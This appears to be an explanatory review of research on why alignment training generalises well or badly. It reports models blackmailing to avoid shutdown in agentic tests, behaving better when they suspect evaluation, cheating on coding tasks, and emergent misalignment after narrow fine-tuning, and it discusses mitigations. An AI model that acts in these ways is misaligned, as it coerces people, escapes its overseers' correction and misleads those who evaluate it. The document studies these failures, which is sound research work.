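Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenes, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenes. The two models differ in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

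A model trained on test-like scenes could learn the narrow rule "behave well when this looks like a test". Greenblatt and Pan (2025) argued in a LessWrong post that Sonnet 4.5 behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated, and that training on alignment tests seems to be the cause. The advice dataset gives a model less opportunity to learn this rule, because its chats do not resemble the tests. But low scores after advice training could still partly reflect better recognition of tests, and the audits are tests too.

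### Why reasons might help

Kutasov and colleagues suggest that reasons teach the principle behind good conduct, while examples of conduct alone may not. The Bayesian account of underspecified examples gives one way to understand this. Suppose that "do not coerce people" and "decline the bait in scenes like this" both predict a refusal with probability 0.99. No number of bare refusals can then separate them. Now suppose that the response also explains why threats are wrong, and that the broad rule predicts this explanation with probability 0.5 and the narrow one with probability 0.1. One such response multiplies the odds in favour of the broad rule by five, and three multiply them by 125. (The numbers are invented.)

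A third rule, "discuss ethics and decline in scenes like this", fits these responses equally well. This may be why test-like scenes did not improve the audit results even when the responses included ethical reasoning. Advice to a user in a different situation is evidence against this rule, so the best dataset probably needed both the reasons and the different situation.

The final rewriting mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour stayed at 19% without it. The drafts had also followed instructions to respect the constitution, so merely mentioning principles was evidently not enough. Kutasov and colleagues did not isolate what the rewriting added, which may have been better reasons, better advice or both.

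They also tried to change what a model expects of an AI before it learns from chats. They trained models on invented articles, podcast transcripts and discussions about the constitution, along with stories about AIs behaving admirably in situations that didn't involve blackmail. A large set of these documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (These rates cover only blackmail, in models with less safety training, so they are not comparable with the 22% in the table.) Adding about 12,000 stories that emphasised healthy ways of handling difficult conversations reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the documents alone. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

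In Bayesian terms, such documents change the prior. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different statements of values, then on identical examples of good conduct. The models could end up with different values because the examples were consistent with more than one set of values, and the earlier documents determined which set each model learned.

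### Did Claude know that it was blackmail?

Some models named what they were about to do. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because its main goal, which the test had assigned, was to serve American interests. The model had the concept of blackmail and evidently saw that it might apply, but it probably applied "pursue the assigned goal" instead. It may also have been playing the AI it expected in such a story.

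After training on the advice, a model in the same test called the threat manipulative and unethical, and accepted the shutdown. The training probably changed how much weight the model gave the concept of blackmail in its decision, since three million tokens about other people's dilemmas are unlikely to have taught it what blackmail is.

Training on documents left another gap between holding values and acting on them. Models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. They could describe the intended character without fully adopting it, and even Claude Opus 4.5 still showed the difference. However, models that were better at answering open questions about the constitution also blackmailed less, so they had learned more than how to recite it.

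Evidence from written reasoning may become harder to find. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, partly to find out what they were "thinking" when they misbehaved.

Lindsey is also less optimistic about training. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This was seven months after Kutasov and colleagues published their results, so their methods had not solved the problem.

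Safety training can also generalise well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. However, these methods were the best of many attempts and targeted failures that are already easy to measure, whereas Lindsey is describing efforts to shape a whole character.

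### Alice, Bob and the missing third policy

Training can also make a model worse in situations the training doesn't cover. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a model in which this is easy to see. A policy here is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy varies with the kind of prompt.

The experiment used Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", which had no bearing on the correct answer. The experiment also used two invented characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse. Both begin by stating their names.

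The researchers wrote both Alice's and Bob's responses to 375 questions under each label, for a total of 1,500 examples, and trained the model to imitate them. The model then responded as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, and answered 40% of the questions correctly under each label.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on questions with label A only. They rewarded correct answers and gave no reward for using either name. The model soon responded as Alice every time. Its accuracy under label A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original Gemma's 65%, and its accuracy under label B fell to zero. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model responded as Bob and refused every question with label A.

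The mathematics treats the model as a weighted mixture of policies:

π(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of response *y* to prompt *x*, πᵢ is one of the policies, and *wᵢ* is its weight. Each weight depends on a score, and a higher score means a larger weight. Under gradient ascent, the usual way to increase reward step by step, a policy's score changes at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

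where *rᵢ* is the policy's average reward in training and *r̄* is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns 0, and each has a weight of 0.5. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually disappears from the mixture. Bob's skill under label B can't save him, because training never measures it.

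They also prove that when two policies share the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead. If the researchers' mixture had included a third character, Carol, who answers correctly under both labels, she would have earned as much as Alice on questions with label A, and whichever of the two started with more weight would have pulled further ahead. Without Carol, reinforcement learning had no generally helpful policy to select. The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but it does not measure how likely they are in models whose earlier training included many characters like Carol.

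The same applies to two larger versions. In one, the questions had six labels, and each of 20 characters answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. After training on A, D and F, the model answered about 60% of questions correctly under those labels and none under the others. In the other version, the labels were years, and each character refused questions from after its own cutoff. Training on questions from 2025 made the 2025 cutoff the most common, and further training on questions from 2026 made the 2026 cutoff the most common. Accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero. Developers who keep retraining a model on recent tasks could likewise keep correcting its behaviour on those tasks without improving it on the next one.

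The evidence that the model held the answers is unusually good, because it answered the same questions correctly under another label. It is less clear that the model held the intended rule, "answer whatever the label says". The original Gemma followed that rule, but the researchers then trained it on characters who never did. Their result does not depend entirely on artificial labels. When the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and science, training on either still reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

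### A narrow fault that spreads

Training can also fail in the opposite way, by teaching a concept much broader than its examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The fine-tuned model said, for example, that AI should enslave humans. This spread from a narrow fault to general harmfulness is called emergent misalignment.

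In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, and training on the same code did not make the model harmful in general. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the broader harm. This suggests that the model had learned from the deception in the original examples, where the assistant was deceiving someone. Those examples fit the concept "be the kind of assistant that harms people" as well as they fit "write insecure code".

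Training a model on a fault that isn't dangerous can still make it misbehave in other ways. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes in art, and its misalignment score rose from 0.03 to 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score combined four measures: false answers, harmful answers to open questions, willingness to disable monitoring, and willingness to frame a colleague.

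A model may learn a broad concept even when a narrow one would fit its training data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained to give bad advice on one subject learns to give bad advice generally, unless training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. The general behaviour fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model and was more robust to disturbances. To give bad advice only in medicine, for example, the model must learn an extra condition, and training on the examples never rewards it for doing so.

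Pretraining (the initial training on text) probably makes the broad concept readily available to the model, because fiction and online arguments contain plenty of malicious characters. Tagade and colleagues review work in which a single direction in the activations, associated with a toxic character, strongly controlled emergent misalignment and predicted which models would show it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, to the same neurons in the original models. They concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. This is evidence that the model held the competing concept before anyone trained it on a fault.

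Tagade and colleagues propose another explanation, that the training destabilises a model's usual character instead of giving it a coherent evil one. They asked each fine-tuned model "Who are you?" 100 times. Most gave inconsistent answers that often failed to name their developer. Most also could no longer distinguish their own summaries from another model's. Training models on random answers to that summary task made their misalignment worse, so confusion about identity seems to contribute to it. But a model could be confused about its identity and still follow one general concept of bad behaviour, so the two explanations are compatible.

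The misaligned models also appear to have kept their earlier ability to behave well. GPT-4.1's average score fell from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08 after further fine-tuning on 2,000 harmless examples, whether these were correct medical advice, general-knowledge questions or practice at recognising its own summaries. None of these datasets could have taught good conduct from scratch in so few examples. Some of the other models recovered less completely.

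### Changing which concept training selects

Removing bad examples from the training data is the simplest way to prevent unwanted lessons, but it often fails. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been trained on responses written by another model, its teacher, and that blackmailed people in the test described above. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not. The model had learned the behaviour from responses that showed no obvious sign of it, and the researchers could not identify which features of those responses were responsible.

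**Inoculation prompting** keeps the bad examples in the training data but adds an instruction that asks for the bad behavior. For example, a developer puts "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each harmful response during training, then leaves the sentence out when people use the model. Because the model can produce the harmful responses by following the instruction, training puts less pressure on it to become harmful by default.

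In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on responses that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English at test time. The model could produce either feature without the other, and the instruction determined which one it learned to use by default.

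The method has also worked on a more serious problem. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model became more generally misaligned as it learned to cheat on coding tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated in nearly every run.

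The same logic can strengthen good behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before training examples of good behaviour, and report that this reduced misbehaviour further. Because these examples go against the instruction, a model trained on them cannot be learning merely to follow the prompt.

Inoculation itself teaches the model a rule, which is to misbehave when prompted to. In Tagade and colleagues' experiments, prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring misalignment back. Mixing in examples of the model answering questions about itself reduced average misalignment more than inoculation did, though it was most effective when the examples added 50% to the training data. Combining the two methods worked best and also reduced the misalignment that similar prompts brought back, while the model still learned the unpopular tastes.

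**Concept ablation fine-tuning** changes the activations and leaves the training data alone. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*. They looked for directions in a model's activations that corresponded to unwanted concepts, then deleted those directions throughout fine-tuning:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

The list of activations is *h*, the unwanted direction is *v*, which has length 1, and *h · v* measures how far *h* points along *v*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), removing the part of *h* along *v* leaves (0, 4). Training cannot use a concept when the activation along its direction is always zero, so it has to fit the examples some other way. After training, the model runs with nothing removed.

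On the insecure code task, this reduced harmful answers to general questions by a factor of about ten without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. The result shows that the model could learn the narrow concept, and that it had learned the broad one because that was easier. But someone must first find and recognise the unwanted direction, which is easier for cartoonish villainy than for a rule like "behave well when this looks like a test".
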